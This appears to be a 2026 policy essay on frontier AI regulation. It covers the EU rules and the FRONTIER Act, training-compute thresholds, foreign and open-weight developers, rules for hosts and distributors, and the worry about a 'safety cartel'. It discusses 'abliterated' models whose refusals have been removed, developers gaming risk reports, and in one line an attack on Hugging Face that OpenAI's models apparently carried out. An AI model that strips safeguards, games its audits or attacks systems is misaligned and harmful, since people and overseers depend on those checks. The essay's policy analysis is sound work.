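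Some critics think the principles don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts the reports and audits would be effective. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic couldn't easily game.

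### Developers that the laws miss

A threshold measured in training operations is meant to exempt small developers, but it can also exempt capable models. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the total is at most about 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or 7.6 × 10²⁴. That is below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one, although the model came close to a leading hosted system on general tests. The total would be higher if regulators counted the computing used to generate any training data written by other models.

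Better training methods will widen this gap. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would then take 10²⁶ in 2027 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2029. From 2027, a new developer could train an equally capable model without being covered by a law that applies only above 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. The EU is better prepared, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

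The marginal risk might be lower by 2029, because such a model would no longer be at the frontier and defenders would have had three years to prepare. But this argument is weak where the danger doesn't fade, as with help in making a biological weapon.

The gap for foreign developers is mostly in enforcement, because the laws do cover them on paper. The EU's rules apply to anyone who offers a model there, and its exemption for open-source models doesn't extend to those with systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". Revenue tests count a developer's affiliates, so Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is far above every threshold, but an independent start-up that gives its weights away may stay below $500 million. A regulator can fine a company that has customers or property in its territory, but it has little power over one with neither,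 and people can still download that company's models.

Rules about release can't affect weights already in circulation, and the laws barely cover the people who alter them. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Hugging Face and other sites offer many such "abliterated" models. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, explained that removing the refusals doesn't make a model more capable and only lets it answer requests it would otherwise have declined.

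### Chips, hosts, distributors and customers

Lawmakers who can't bind a foreign developer may still be able to slow it down. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Amodei wants Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and act against distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers). Such measures lengthen the foreign developer's catch-up lag without raising its threshold, so a law that binds everyone else has more effect. If export controls delayed developer K from month 7 to month 10 in the five-developer example, the others' caution would delay public access by ten months instead of seven.

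Rules for cloud companies can also limit access to a model after its release. Few people have the hardware to run Kimi K3, so most who want to use it must rent access. If American and European hosts had to refuse models that hadn't passed a safety test, ordinary access to K3 would shrink a great deal, though a state agency could buy its own hardware. The same rule would do almost nothing about gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single processor. As capable models become cheaper to run, rules for hosts become less effective.

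The law could require sites that distribute models to remove versions with the safeguards stripped out. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would go further and prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Supporters of open models say that researchers learn how AI behaves by removing its guardrails. Flick finds the claim plausible but doesn't "really buy it", and thinks the harm outweighs the benefit once such models are public. An exception for registered researchers might satisfy both sides. With or without the exception, the rule would hinder casual misusers more than determined ones.

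Rules for commercial users work differently, by taking away a careless developer's customers. Developer K earned 688 by staying outside the others' agreement and would have earned 100 by joining, so it would prefer to join only if staying out lost it more than about 85% of its sales (1 − 100/688). A law that stopped hospitals, banks and public offices from using untested models might not take away that many sales, but it would protect those institutions' patients and customers from accidents. It would not stop criminals from using untested models.

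States would keep this power under the FRONTIER Act, which leaves them free to regulate users and state procurement. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people hacked by an AI agent sue its operator as well as its developer. Someone running a downloaded model could then be held liable, if the victim could identify them. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes has the same limit, because private users must be found before the ban can be enforced against them.

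### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

The companies asking for these laws are losing ground to cheaper rivals. In September Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce competitors, both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow frontier development was "very suspicious", because they came just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price. She thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of the safety views are sincere, but warns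 against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

The laws' thresholds address part of this objection, because the heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. If the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit cost $5 million, a company in the "large" tier could afford it, since such a company spends at least $333 million a year on AI development and the audit would equal at most 1.5% of that. The audit could still take 30% of revenue at the smallest company in the tier, which might bring in only $17 million a year. Start-ups too small for the tier would pay nothing for the audit.

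A warning with a selfish motive can still be true, and models without refusals do exist. OpenAI's own closed models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which supports rules for hosted and internal models at least as much as rules against open ones. Von Thun doesn't oppose regulation, but he prefers the EU's approach, in which public authorities set the duties, and he thinks closing the market to Chinese AI would be a mistake.

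His concern applies more strongly to the measures that would close the gaps. Exempting small and open developers preserves competition but leaves the lowest standard unchanged. Extending the duties to them would raise it, but for open weights a strict standard could amount to a ban, because no developer can yet guarantee that safeguards will survive retraining. Incumbents would then no longer face cheap rivals, and the hospitals, researchers and small firms that rely on downloadable models would be worse off.

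The damage would be smaller if a regulator rather than the leading companies decided which capabilities are too dangerous to publish, and kept the list short. A rule against releasing the weights of a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon would affect few open models today, provided that testers independent of both sides measured that help. A rule based on the number of training operations or on general ability would restrict many harmless models. Even the narrow rule depends on Chinese developers accepting it or on some way to keep their weights from spreading, which no law or bill described here provides.
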